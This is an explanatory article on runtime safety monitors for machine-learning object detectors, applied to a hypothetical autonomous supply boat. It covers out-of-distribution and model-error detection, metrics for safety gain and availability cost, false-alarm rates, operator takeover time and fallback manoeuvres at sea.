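An autoencoder's reconstruction error can in principle reveal new content, but small objects barely affect it when it is measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel errors. For a greyscale image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.02 per pixel gives a total of 28.8. If the autoencoder replaces a 200-pixel kayak with water, and each of those pixels is wrong by 0.5, the total rises only to 29.7. An ordinary change in the waves could easily have a larger effect.

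Thick fog causes the opposite problem. An almost uniform image is easy to compress and rebuild, so its reconstruction error may be lower than that of a clear harbour scene. Some monitors therefore also look for outliers in the compressed list of numbers.

### A digital twin that monitors motion

An autoencoder can check any list of numbers, not only pixels. *Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) uses one to check how a vessel moves. The inputs to its system, ODDIT, include forward speed, rate of turn, rudder angle and propeller speed, measured once a second, but no camera images.

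A digital twin is a model that runs alongside a real machine and takes in its data. ODDIT's twin consists of two neural networks, both trained on normal voyages. One uses the last 60 seconds of motion to predict the next 60. The other is an autoencoder that rebuilds each predicted state and raises an alarm if the error exceeds the three-standard-deviation limit. The twin is meant to warn of an unusual state before the vessel reaches it.

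Isaku and colleagues tested ODDIT only in a simulator, with models of two large cargo ships, two underwater vehicles and a small uncrewed surface boat. Each disturbance lasted two minutes. They reported AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed state gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% is no better than chance. They also reported the share of normal states that raise no alarm when the alarm threshold is set to catch 95% of the disturbed ones.

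| Disturbance | Vessels | AUROC | Normal states without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors in the position readings | 4 | 94.3 to 99.6% | 83.4 to 99.3% |
| Rudder at 40° to 50°, against 10° to 30° in training | 3 | 91.9 to 99.2% | 64.7 to 97.0% |
| Current of 0.65 m/s, against 0.5 m/s in training | 3 | 99.9% or more | 99.7% or more |

The lowest figure, 64.7%, comes from one of the underwater vehicles with its rudder at 50°. At that rate, about 35% of normal states would raise an alarm.

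The near-perfect results for current are less impressive than they look, because training used a current of about 0.5 m/s throughout and an increase of only 0.15 m/s, or 0.3 knots, counted as abnormal. The supply boat would probably meet larger changes on an ordinary trip between islands. Its developers would have to include those changes in the training data, which would make real disturbances harder to separate from normal motion. For detecting changes in current, measuring the gap between predicted and actual motion worked about as well as the autoencoder.

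A high limit normally reduces false alarms but misses more unusual states, yet Isaku and colleagues say that their three-standard-deviation limit favours catching unusual states. If the errors on normal data follow a bell curve, only about one normal state in 740 exceeds the limit, but many mildly unusual states also stay below it.

A monitor like this could help a camera indirectly, for example by warning of violent rolling that will blur the images. It can't reveal a missed kayak, because a boat that fails to detect a kayak stays on its course and moves normally.

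### Checks on the model's internal values and outputs

A neural network processes an image in layers, each producing a list of numbers. The numbers from the later layers, called features, summarize what the network has extracted from the image. The network then computes the logits, one raw number per class, and converts them into confidence scores. OMS monitors check for unusual features, unusual logits or implausible boxes.

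**Distance between features.** Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 to describe the features of the training images with bell-shaped distributions and to measure how far a new image is from them. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, $\mu_c$ is the average list for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ records how the features vary together, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

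$$M(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

The Mahalanobis distance differs from ordinary distance because it uses the matrix $\Sigma$. Suppose one feature responds to a hull and another to a wake, each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because moving boats have both. A boat with the values (2, 2) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4.2. A drifting boat with a clear hull and no wake has the values (2, −2). Its ordinary distance from the mean is the same, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 80, so the monitor would reject it even if the detector had found it.

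**Softmax and energy.** Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017 to reject outputs with low confidence. A classifier usually turns its logits $z_k$ into scores that add up to 1 with the softmax function, and the monitor uses the highest of them:

$$s(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

This score depends only on the differences between the logits. Logits of (10, 5, 5) and of (2, −3, −3) both give 98.7%, although the second set contains much weaker evidence for every class. The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the overall level:

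$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The energy is −10.0 for the first set and −2.0 for the second, so a monitor that rejects energies above −5 would accept the first and reject the second. Both methods need little extra computation because they reuse numbers the model has already calculated. But those numbers also reflect the model's mistakes, so an image of a breaking wave passes both checks if the model strongly mistakes the wave for a motorboat.

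**Boxes around internal values.** Outside-the-Box, which Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling proposed in 2020, records the range of values that the model normally produces. Dario and colleagues adapted the idea to a runway detector:

1. Run the detector on the training images and collect the logits behind each of its boxes.
2. Keep only the logits of correct detections.
3. Divide them into groups $F_1, \dots, F_k$ of similar values.
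4. For each group, record the lowest and highest value in every dimension $i$:

$$B_j = \prod_i \Bigl[\min_{v \in F_j} v_i,\ \max_{v \in F_j} v_i\Bigr].$$

5. During operation, accept a detection if its logits lie in at least one $B_j$, and reject it otherwise.

These boxes are regions in the space of logits, not the boxes that the detector draws on the image. Several small regions leave out the empty space between groups, which one large region would include.

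The second step matters because a single stray value can stretch a region. If a group's values in one dimension run from 2 to 9 and one wrong detection has a value of 40, the monitor would accept everything up to 40 in that dimension. Guérin and colleagues tested this step on image classifiers. Leaving out misclassified training images raised the average share of errors that the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%. The gain was small, but few images were left out, as one of the networks had misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images.

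**Consistency over time.** A boat can't vanish for a tenth of a second, so a simple check can compare the detector's boxes across three successive frames. If boxes in the first and third frames overlap but the second has no box there, the detector has probably missed the object in that frame. Similar rules can flag a craft whose label changes from "ferry" to "kayak" and back, or a box with an impossible shape.

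At sea, the software first has to correct for the supply boat's movement. If the boat pitches at 10 degrees per second and the camera records 10 images per second, everything in the image shifts by about 17 pixels between frames, so a kayak 8 pixels high would not overlap its previous position. Waves also hide real kayaks for a moment, which produces an alarm even though the detector has made no error. If the detector misses the kayak in every frame, its output is consistent and there is no alarm.

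Other OMS monitors estimate the model's uncertainty separately from its confidence score. For example, developers can train several models, called an ensemble, and use disagreement among them as a warning.

Much of the literature calls the methods based on features and logits OOD detectors because researchers tested them on unfamiliar images. Dario and colleagues move them all to the OMS group. This grouping shows what a monitor needs access to and when it can run, but not what it detects. A Mahalanobis monitor fitted to all the training images, including those the model gets wrong, uses the model's own features but still measures familiarity. Guérin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2026 classification, had treated OOD and OMS as two ways of evaluating a monitor rather than as two kinds of monitor.

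### When there is no box to score

A classifier gives an output for every image, so a monitor always has something to check. But when an object detector misses a kayak, it outputs no box for it, so a monitor that scores boxes has nothing to reject.

Training makes this worse for unfamiliar objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers train a detector to find the classes on its list and ignore everything else. The training therefore rewards the detector for ignoring an unfamiliar object such as a floating sauna.

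Montoya and colleagues examined the benchmark researchers had been using to compare OOD monitors for detectors. The benchmark runs a trained detector on images that should contain none of the known classes, so that every box is an error, and then measures how well a monitor separates these boxes from boxes on ordinary images. A standard detector trained on driving scenes produced no boxes on 59% of the images in one of the unfamiliar sets, so the published scores for that set came from only about 40% of its images. A monitor could have had a perfect AUROC while the system ignored every unfamiliar object in the images without boxes.

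Some of the benchmark's unfamiliar images also contained people or dining tables, which were known classes that those images were supposed to exclude. A correct box on a person in one of these images therefore counted as an error that the monitor should reject.

Montoya and colleagues removed such images and sorted the rest by their similarity to the training data. They also added measures that use the labelled positions of the unfamiliar objects, including the share of these objects that the detector mistakes for a known class. In tests with three families of detectors, they found that unfamiliar objects similar to the known classes are easier to locate than very different ones, but are more often mistaken for a known class.

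If the same pattern holds at sea, the supply boat's detector might label an unusual houseboat "motorboat", which is harmless, but it would more likely draw no box around a drifting tree trunk. The detector would be most likely to miss the objects that least resemble its training data, which is bad for a boat.

Monitors that examine the whole image don't need a box, but an object of 200 pixels may hardly affect them, as the calculation for the autoencoder suggests. Developers can instead train a second network to recognise missed objects from the detector's internal features, as Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub did for traffic signs in 2019. The second network learns from examples of misses, so it may also fail on kinds of object that its developers never labelled.

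### Does rejecting unfamiliar images make a system safe?

The usual argument for out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors is that models are reliable on data similar to their training data, and that a monitor can detect data that differs from it. A system that rejects the differing data should therefore be safe.

Guérin and colleagues tested how many of two neural networks' errors a perfect OOD monitor would catch. They combined three sets of ordinary images with 27 sets of unusual ones, which contained new classes, changes in appearance or adversarial attacks (small alterations meant to fool the model). Because they knew which set each image came from, they could simulate a monitor that rejected every unusual image and no ordinary one.

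The best case for such a monitor is when the unusual images show classes absent from the training data, because the network misclassifies all of them. Even then, the monitor caught less than 93% of all errors in the median experiment, because the networks also made mistakes on ordinary images. It did worse on images with altered appearance and on adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many images that the networks had classified correctly.

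The model is 93.7% accurate on original CIFAR-10 images and 55.2% accurate on images at three times the brightness. On 10,000 of each, it would make 630 errors on the originals and 4,480 on the bright images. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor would reject all the bright images, which would catch 88% of the errors but also discard 5,520 correct answers.

The mix of images in these experiments also makes the monitor look better than it would in service, where unfamiliar images are usually much rarer. With 10,000 ordinary images and 100 of new classes, the same model makes 630 errors on the ordinary images and 100 on the new ones, so the perfect OOD monitor catches 14% of the errors.

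A defender of OOD monitors can reply that they are meant to keep a detector's measured recall valid, not to catch individual errors. Developers measure recall on familiar images, and the monitor ensures that the images at sea stay familiar enough for that figure to apply. This is a better argument, but for a more limited benefit. If the supply boat's detector has a measured recall of 80%, a perfect OOD monitor would help keep it near 80%, and the detector would still miss about one craft in five.

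Even this can fail if the monitor judges images one at a time. If the boat moves to waters with more kayaks, average recall falls even though each image may look familiar. Guérin and colleagues mention an alternative definition, under which a whole set of images is out of distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. Applying this definition could reveal a gradual decline, but it requires labels and can't be used to judge the boat's current image.

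The argument also assumes that a monitor can learn to recognise unfamiliar data from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) that, in general, no training method can approach the best achievable monitor for every kind of unfamiliar data, however much familiar data it learns from.

A method that learns only from training images can't always produce the best monitor, partly because familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. Suppose 5% of the boat's training images are hazy. In one harbour, the unfamiliar images are all hazy too, and they are so common that the best monitor would reject haze. In another harbour, the unfamiliar images are all dark, and the best monitor would accept haze. The training images are the same for both harbours, so the method must produce the same monitor, which can't be the best in both.

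Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that OOD detection can be impossible to learn even if familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap and the amount of training data may vary from case to case. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Learning can fail because a finite training set always fits infinitely many possible boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar data.

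Learning becomes possible if there is a gap between the two kinds of data. Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. Garov and Chaudhuri's general procedure then reduces to a simple rule, which is to accept a new input $x$ exactly when it is close enough to some training example $x_i$:

$$\min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert \le \tau.$$

This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. But the training set may have to be enormous. If the familiar inputs fill a ball of radius $10\tau$ in $n$ dimensions, covering the ball takes at least $10^n$ examples. That is 100,000 examples for five dimensions and far too many to collect for a few hundred, and an image has millions of pixels.

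The gap may also be a poor measure of unfamiliarity at sea. Brightening every pixel of a 1,920 by 1,080 greyscale image by 0.01 shifts the image by a pixel-by-pixel distance of 14.4, while adding a 200-pixel kayak that differs from the water by 0.5 shifts it by only 7.1. A barely visible change in the light would therefore count as twice as unfamiliar as an extra craft. Distances between a network's features may reflect content better, but the gap then depends on which features the network has learned.

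Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing monitors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have convenient properties such as a gap. This is plausible. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes OpenOOD, a widely used set of benchmarks that separates unfamiliar images whose content is similar to the training images ("near") from those whose content is very different ("far"). For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the far sets include handwritten digits and photographs of textures. A boat's camera will rarely record either, but it will often record a craft that looks somewhat like those in the training set.

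These theorems rule out a monitor guaranteed to work on every possible kind of unfamiliar data. A particular monitor may still work in a particular harbour, and Fang and colleagues also prove that learning can succeed when the unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style. They conclude that developers should design different monitors for different settings.

To find out whether a monitor works for the supply boat, a developer therefore has to test it on images from the boat's own waters, and the result depends partly on the choice of score. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 combinations of images and networks, and the ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on finding unusual images or on finding the model's errors. Outside-the-Box had a clear lead in the share of errors it caught, but not in finding unusual images, so a developer who chose by the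 usual OOD score could have passed it over.

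## What monitors catch, what they cost and whether they warn in time

A monitor that rejected every image would catch all of the detector's errors, but it would also discard every correct output and make the system unusable. Developers therefore have to judge a monitor by the errors it catches, the errors it misses and the correct outputs it discards. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure for each.

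Suppose there are $n$ test images. For image $x_i$, the detector's output is $f(x_i)$ and the right answer is $y_i$, and $m(x_i)$ is 1 if the monitor rejects the image and 0 if it accepts it. In their simplest form, the measures are

$$SG = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) \ne y_i,\ m(x_i) = 1\}$$

$$RH = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) \ne y_i,\ m(x_i) = 0\}$$

$$AC = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i,\ m(x_i) = 1\}$$

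where $\#$ is the number of images that meet the conditions. $SG$ is the safety gain, $RH$ the residual hazard and $AC$ the availability cost. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the detector's own error rate.

For example, suppose the detector is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 150 of those and 100 of the other 800. The safety gain is 15%, the residual hazard 5% and the availability cost 10%. A monitor that rejected 250 images at random would have a safety gain of about 5% and an availability cost of about 20%. A safety gain is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with that of random rejection.

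### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues used these measures to test three monitors in series on their runway detector. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, the OOD monitor checked four image statistics, and the OMS monitor checked the logits for each predicted box. The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small version of a common model. They tuned it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and the test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others.

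A box counted as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
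| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

(The last column follows from the others. It is the residual hazard divided by the share of images that the monitors accept.)

With all three monitors, the residual hazard falls from 20.2% to 10.5%. But the monitors reject 40.8% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would reduce the hazard to about 12%. The detector is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accept, which is only slightly better than the 20.2% without any monitor.

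The OMS monitor did best, with errors in about 38% of the images it rejected, nearly twice the share in the whole test set. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two increased the loss of availability from 20.3% to 31.1% without lowering the error rate among accepted images.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the safety gain of a combination is close to the sum of the separate gains. This is weak evidence, since three monitors that rejected images at random, independently of each other, would also have gains that nearly add up.

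The ODD monitor's result reflects the choice of ODD more than the quality of the monitor. The detector was wrong on 22.4% of the images outside the landing cone and on 19.6% of those inside it, so the cone barely separates hard images from easy ones. In the German drone flights, however, the detector did much better within the limits than outside them. The rejected images can still count as a loss, even though the designers never intended the system to work outside the cone. If the detector works about as well there, the owners are giving up those images for very little safety.

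### Fog, frosted glass and noise

In a second test, Dario and colleagues altered the same images with five effects at three strengths each and ran the OOD and OMS monitors on them. Some of the results differ sharply:

| Alteration | Errors without a monitor | OOD: safety gain | OOD: availability cost | OMS: safety gain | OMS: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
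| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In the heaviest fog, the OOD monitor detected the fog, as intended, and rejected almost every image. It caught nearly all the detector's errors, but it also rejected images the detector had handled correctly, which made up 66.6% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such images are rare in practice. That may be true for an aircraft that rarely lands in fog, but in an archipelago fog can last all morning. The boat would lose the use of its camera for hours, even though the detector was still right on about 71% of the images.

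By contrast, medium frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, nearly doubled the errors, yet the OOD monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, about the same share as without any blur. Of the five effects, this one is probably the closest to salt on a camera window, which the supply boat can detect only from its images.

The OMS monitor missed most of the errors caused by heavy noise. One likely reason is that the detector drew no box on many of these images, which left the monitor with no logits to check.

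All the images were synthetic, and the software-generated fog lacked many effects of real weather. The experiment also used one small detector and deliberately simple monitors, so better ones might achieve much more. Every test image contained a runway, so the results don't show how the system behaves when there isn't one. The figures are good evidence of the kind of trade-off a developer faces, but not of its size on a boat. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they measured is too low for safety-critical use.

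### From single images to whole trips

Counting images treats every error as equally harmful, and it treats a false alarm as costing one image. In their general form, the measures instead compare everything that happens after an image:

$$SG = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^S_{f,m}(x) - R^S_f(x)\bigr]$$

$$RH = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^S_{f^*}(x) - R^S_{f,m}(x)\bigr]$$

$$AC = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^M_f(x) - R^M_{f,m}(x)\bigr]$$

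Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the conditions of use, $R^S$ is a score for the safety of everything that follows, and $R^M$ is a score for progress with the mission. The subscripts stand for the model alone ($f$), the model with its monitor ($f,m$) and a perfect model ($f^*$).

Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who steps out between parked vehicles. The monitor checked for low contrast and for bounding boxes that appeared implausibly, and any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare.

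| How the monitor is scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By wrong frames | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| By accidents and driving time | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80.0% |

Measured per frame, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors with little downside. But it prevented only about four of the eight accidents, and the share of frames in which the car was moving fell by 80 percentage points. Each run lasted 220 frames, and a single false alarm was enough to end it. Even the accident figures are optimistic, because the simulated car could stop within one frame.

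A false alarm can also make a system less safe. In another of their tests, a drone in an emergency chose a landing zone from an image, and a monitor could veto the choice. If the monitor vetoed every zone, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed 80.5% of the hazard when zones were scored separately, but about a third when the score was based on where the drone came down, because vetoing a good zone sometimes left no better option.

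The simple measures can't show this because they leave out any hazard that a false alarm adds. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, therefore describes evaluations that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor. The supply boat's owners could do this in a simulator and count lost hours and near misses, including near misses caused by unnecessary stops.

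### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose 1% of the boat's frames come from outside its domain. A monitor raises an alarm on 95% of those frames and on 5% of the others. The probability that an alarm is true is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.16.$$

In 10,000 frames there are 95 true alarms and 495 false ones. An operator who finds that five out of six alarms are false may soon ignore them.

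A better detection rate would hardly help. Even if the monitor caught every frame outside the domain, only 17% of its alarms would be true. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise that share to 66%. The share also depends on the weather. On a morning when 30% of frames are outside the domain, 89% of the original monitor's alarms are true. The boat's alarms could therefore be given more weight when fog is forecast.

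If a developer tested the same monitor on equal numbers of frames from inside and outside the domain, 95% of its alarms would be true. The difference comes only from the mix of frames.

### Ten frames of the same wave

Waiting for several alarms in a row filters out fewer false alarms than it would if the errors in successive frames were independent. With independent errors, five consecutive alarms from this monitor would be true more than 99.99% of the time. But a camera that records 10 frames per second produces nearly the same picture in successive frames, so a pale rock that causes a false alarm and stays in view for 20 seconds can cause 200 of them.

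Statisticians express this with an effective number of readings. If every pair among $n$ readings has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent readings. With a correlation of 0.9, ten frames are worth 1.1 independent ones, and a thousand frames are worth hardly any more. In reality, the correlation fades with time, so frames from different minutes or different parts of the route count for more.

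Missed detections are also correlated between frames. If a detector with 80% recall made independent errors, it would miss a kayak in ten successive frames about once in ten million sequences. But a grey kayak in the sun's glitter can easily go undetected in all ten, because the kayak and the glitter change little in a second.

Dario and colleagues met this problem when they set aside images for validation. They kept all images of the same runway together, because those images are so similar that a random split would have leaked information from training into validation. As with the drone intrusions, the supply boat's developers should count encounters instead of frames. A ten-minute recording of three kayaks has 6,000 frames but tests the detector on only three kayaks.

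A second alarm adds much more evidence when it comes from a separate source than when it comes from another frame. Suppose a second monitor has the same error rates as the first but uses a different sensor, and the two monitors' errors are independent. When both raise an alarm, the frame is outside the domain 78% of the time. However, requiring both alarms catches only 90% of the frames outside the domain.

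### Fifty-four seconds

Waiting for more evidence also uses up time. Suppose the supply boat enters a fog bank at 10 knots, and the distance at which its camera can detect a motorboat falls to 0.3 nautical miles (556 metres). A motorboat is just that far ahead and approaching at 10 knots. The time left to manoeuvre is

$$t = \frac{d}{v} - t_{\text{monitor}} - t_{\text{operator}},$$

where $d$ is the distance and $v$ the closing speed. At 20 knots, the boats would meet in 54 seconds. If the monitor needs 10 seconds to confirm the fog and a remote operator needs 30 to understand the situation and take control, 14 seconds remain, and the boats are 144 metres apart. A twelve-metre boat can probably still turn away, but a loaded cargo ship couldn't.

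Thirty seconds leaves the operator little margin. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, cite studies suggesting that someone already in the control room needs about 20 seconds or more to take over. An operator may also be watching several vessels or have had nothing to do for half an hour. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* examines both factors in a simulator, with 32 participants and critical time windows of 20 or 60 seconds.

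Someone resting elsewhere on a ship needs far longer. Wróbel and colleagues asked 47 ship's masters how long they take to reach the bridge and understand an emergency, and the average answer was 2.9 minutes. If the monitor takes another 10 seconds, a closing speed of 20 knots would use up about one nautical mile before any manoeuvre began. In the most stressful cases the masters could remember, they had 8.1 minutes on average, which was usually enough. Some masters, though, gave figures of up to 10 minutes for emergencies. The survey was small and relied on memory.

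The masters also reported that alarms were often of little help. In 37 of the most stressful cases, they rated the watch officer's handover as effective 27 times and the bridge's alarm system only 18 times. When the supply boat's monitor raises an alarm, the operator will have no officer to ask, so a message such as "camera outside its ODD" would leave the operator to find out why. The boat should also send the limit it has exceeded, the craft it last detected and what it is already doing in response.

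The code for autonomous ships specifies "ample time" for the operator but gives no number. The owners can calculate one by rearranging the formula. If the boat needs 20 seconds to manoeuvre, it has to detect the motorboat at least 60 seconds before they would meet, which is a third of a nautical mile at this closing speed. When the camera's range falls below that distance, the boat has to slow down, use another sensor or act without waiting for the operator.

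### Choosing a response

For road vehicles, Shakeri quotes the international standard's view that ODD monitoring lets the system decide when to trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre or ask a human to take over. A boat has more options, and a false alarm costs much more with some than with others:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A few minutes | The other craft is fast, or the boat needs speed to steer |
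| Rely on other sensors | Usually little | Radar misses a kayak, or rain affects both sensors |
| Hand over to a human | The operator's time and attention | The radio link fails, or there is too little time |
| Stop | A delay and possibly a new hazard | Near rocks, in a busy channel or in waves |
| Narrow the permitted domain | Trips lost whenever the excluded condition occurs | Nobody foresaw the condition |

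Slowing down seems the best first response because the boat can do it at once and easily undo it. If the boat drops to 5 knots as soon as the monitor raises an alarm, the time left after the operator's 30 seconds rises from 14 seconds to about 29, ignoring the time it takes to lose speed. Because an unnecessary slowdown does so little harm, the monitor can use a more sensitive threshold for slowing down than for stopping.

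Relying on another sensor can give even more time. If the radar detects the motorboat at one nautical mile, the boats are three minutes from meeting. The monitor and the operator take 40 seconds of that, which leaves 140. But this works only for craft that the radar has reliably detected in tests.

The owners ashore decide whether to narrow the domain, so narrowing it can't help during the encounter in the fog. It suits conditions that recur on a schedule. If evening trips to the west regularly end in glare, the owners can move them to the morning, and no monitor or operator has to react in time. They should first check that the detector really does worse in the conditions they plan to exclude. In the landing cone example, it did only slightly worse.

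A vehicle that hands over to a remote operator depends on its radio link. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and requests guidance from a remote operator. If the connection fails halfway through, the operator can't steer and the automation wasn't designed to drive there. They propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated onboard system could still bring the vehicle to an acceptable condition by itself.

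The same rule makes sense at sea. If the supply boat calls its operator because of fog, it must still be able to act sensibly in fog when the link fails. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, similarly concluded that a remotely navigated vessel on inland waterways must keep a competent operator in the wheelhouse unless it has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can keep a safe position or track.

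### Why stopping can be hazardous

On the road, the usual last resort is a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), the January definition described a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision, but the June version required the vehicle to stop.

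Even on the road, stopping may not be safe. Several researchers behind the remote-driving proposal had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection and braked in a straight line on a city street with another vehicle behind it. They found this fallback unsafe under their assumptions. Brettin and colleagues distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state because the lowest risk a vehicle can reach may still be too high.

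Unlike a parked car, a boat that stops its engine drifts with the wind and current. At one knot, it reaches rocks 200 metres away in six and a half minutes. Its rudder has little effect without water flowing past it, so it can't quickly move out of another vessel's way. It may also turn side-on to the waves and roll more, which blurs the camera image and can take the camera further outside its ODD.

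Stopping suddenly can also cause a collision with another vessel. A ferry that has altered course to pass behind the supply boat, for example, may be heading straight for it if it stops. In fog, a ship travelling at 15 knots that first detects the stopped boat 0.3 nautical miles away has 72 seconds to avoid it, and in a narrow channel the ship may have no room to turn.

The earlier BSI wording suits a boat better than the later one. Depending on the place, the state with the lowest likelihood of a collision could be holding position under power, anchoring outside the channel, or continuing slowly along a track that the owners have checked for depth. IMO's code allows this, since it calls for fallback states with an assessed risk and does not require the ship to stop. The owners of the supply boat should choose a state for each part of the route, because a stop that is safe on the open route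 may be dangerous in the harbour entrance.

### Forecasting the exit

All these responses work better with more warning. The 54 seconds are tight because the monitor starts working only when the boat is already in the fog. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, propose that a car should forecast its ODD variables and warn before any of them crosses a limit.

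Write $G_t$ for the measured conditions at time $t$, $\mathcal{G}$ for the ODD and $D_t$ for all data so far. The system calculates the probability of being outside the ODD $k$ steps later and compares it with two thresholds:

$$P(G_{t+k} \notin \mathcal{G} \mid D_t) > p_{\text{warn}} \quad \text{or} \quad P(G_{t+k} \notin \mathcal{G} \mid D_t) > p_{\text{crit}}$$

Exceeding the lower threshold triggers a standard warning, and exceeding the higher one triggers a critical warning. The forecast must cover at least the human's reaction time plus a safety margin. For a car, the researchers give the example of ten half-second steps, which would be far too short for the supply boat's operator.

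One of their forecasting models treats the true value as a random walk that the sensor measures with some noise. Suppose the boat's visibility is now 2,600 metres, the limit is 2,000 metres, and visibility changes randomly from minute to minute with a standard deviation of 200 metres. Ignoring sensor noise, the standard deviation after nine minutes is $200\sqrt{9} = 600$ metres, so the probability of being below the limit at that moment is 16%. This falls between the warning thresholds of 10% and 30%, so the operator gets a standard warning nine minutes ahead.

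This calculation probably understates the danger because it considers only the ninth minute and assumes no trend. Visibility could fall below the limit earlier and then recover. For a random walk, the probability of crossing the limit at some point in the nine minutes is almost twice the probability of being below it at the end. If visibility has been falling by 50 metres a minute and continues to do so, the probability of being below the limit at nine minutes is 40%, enough for a critical warning. A boat's forecast should therefore include trends and check the whole period.

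Early warnings are also often wrong. At a probability of 16%, most are not followed by an exit at the forecast time, so they should trigger only minor responses, such as slowing the boat or having the operator start watching its display. Ríos Insua and colleagues tested their methods only in a simulated case study of a car, so we don't know how well they would work for weather at sea.

The boat can predict some exits without a statistical forecast, such as those caused by a low sun, because it can calculate the sun's position in advance. Others happen too quickly to forecast. A wave can splash the camera window in less than a second, and the time budget then depends on what the boat's other sensors can detect.
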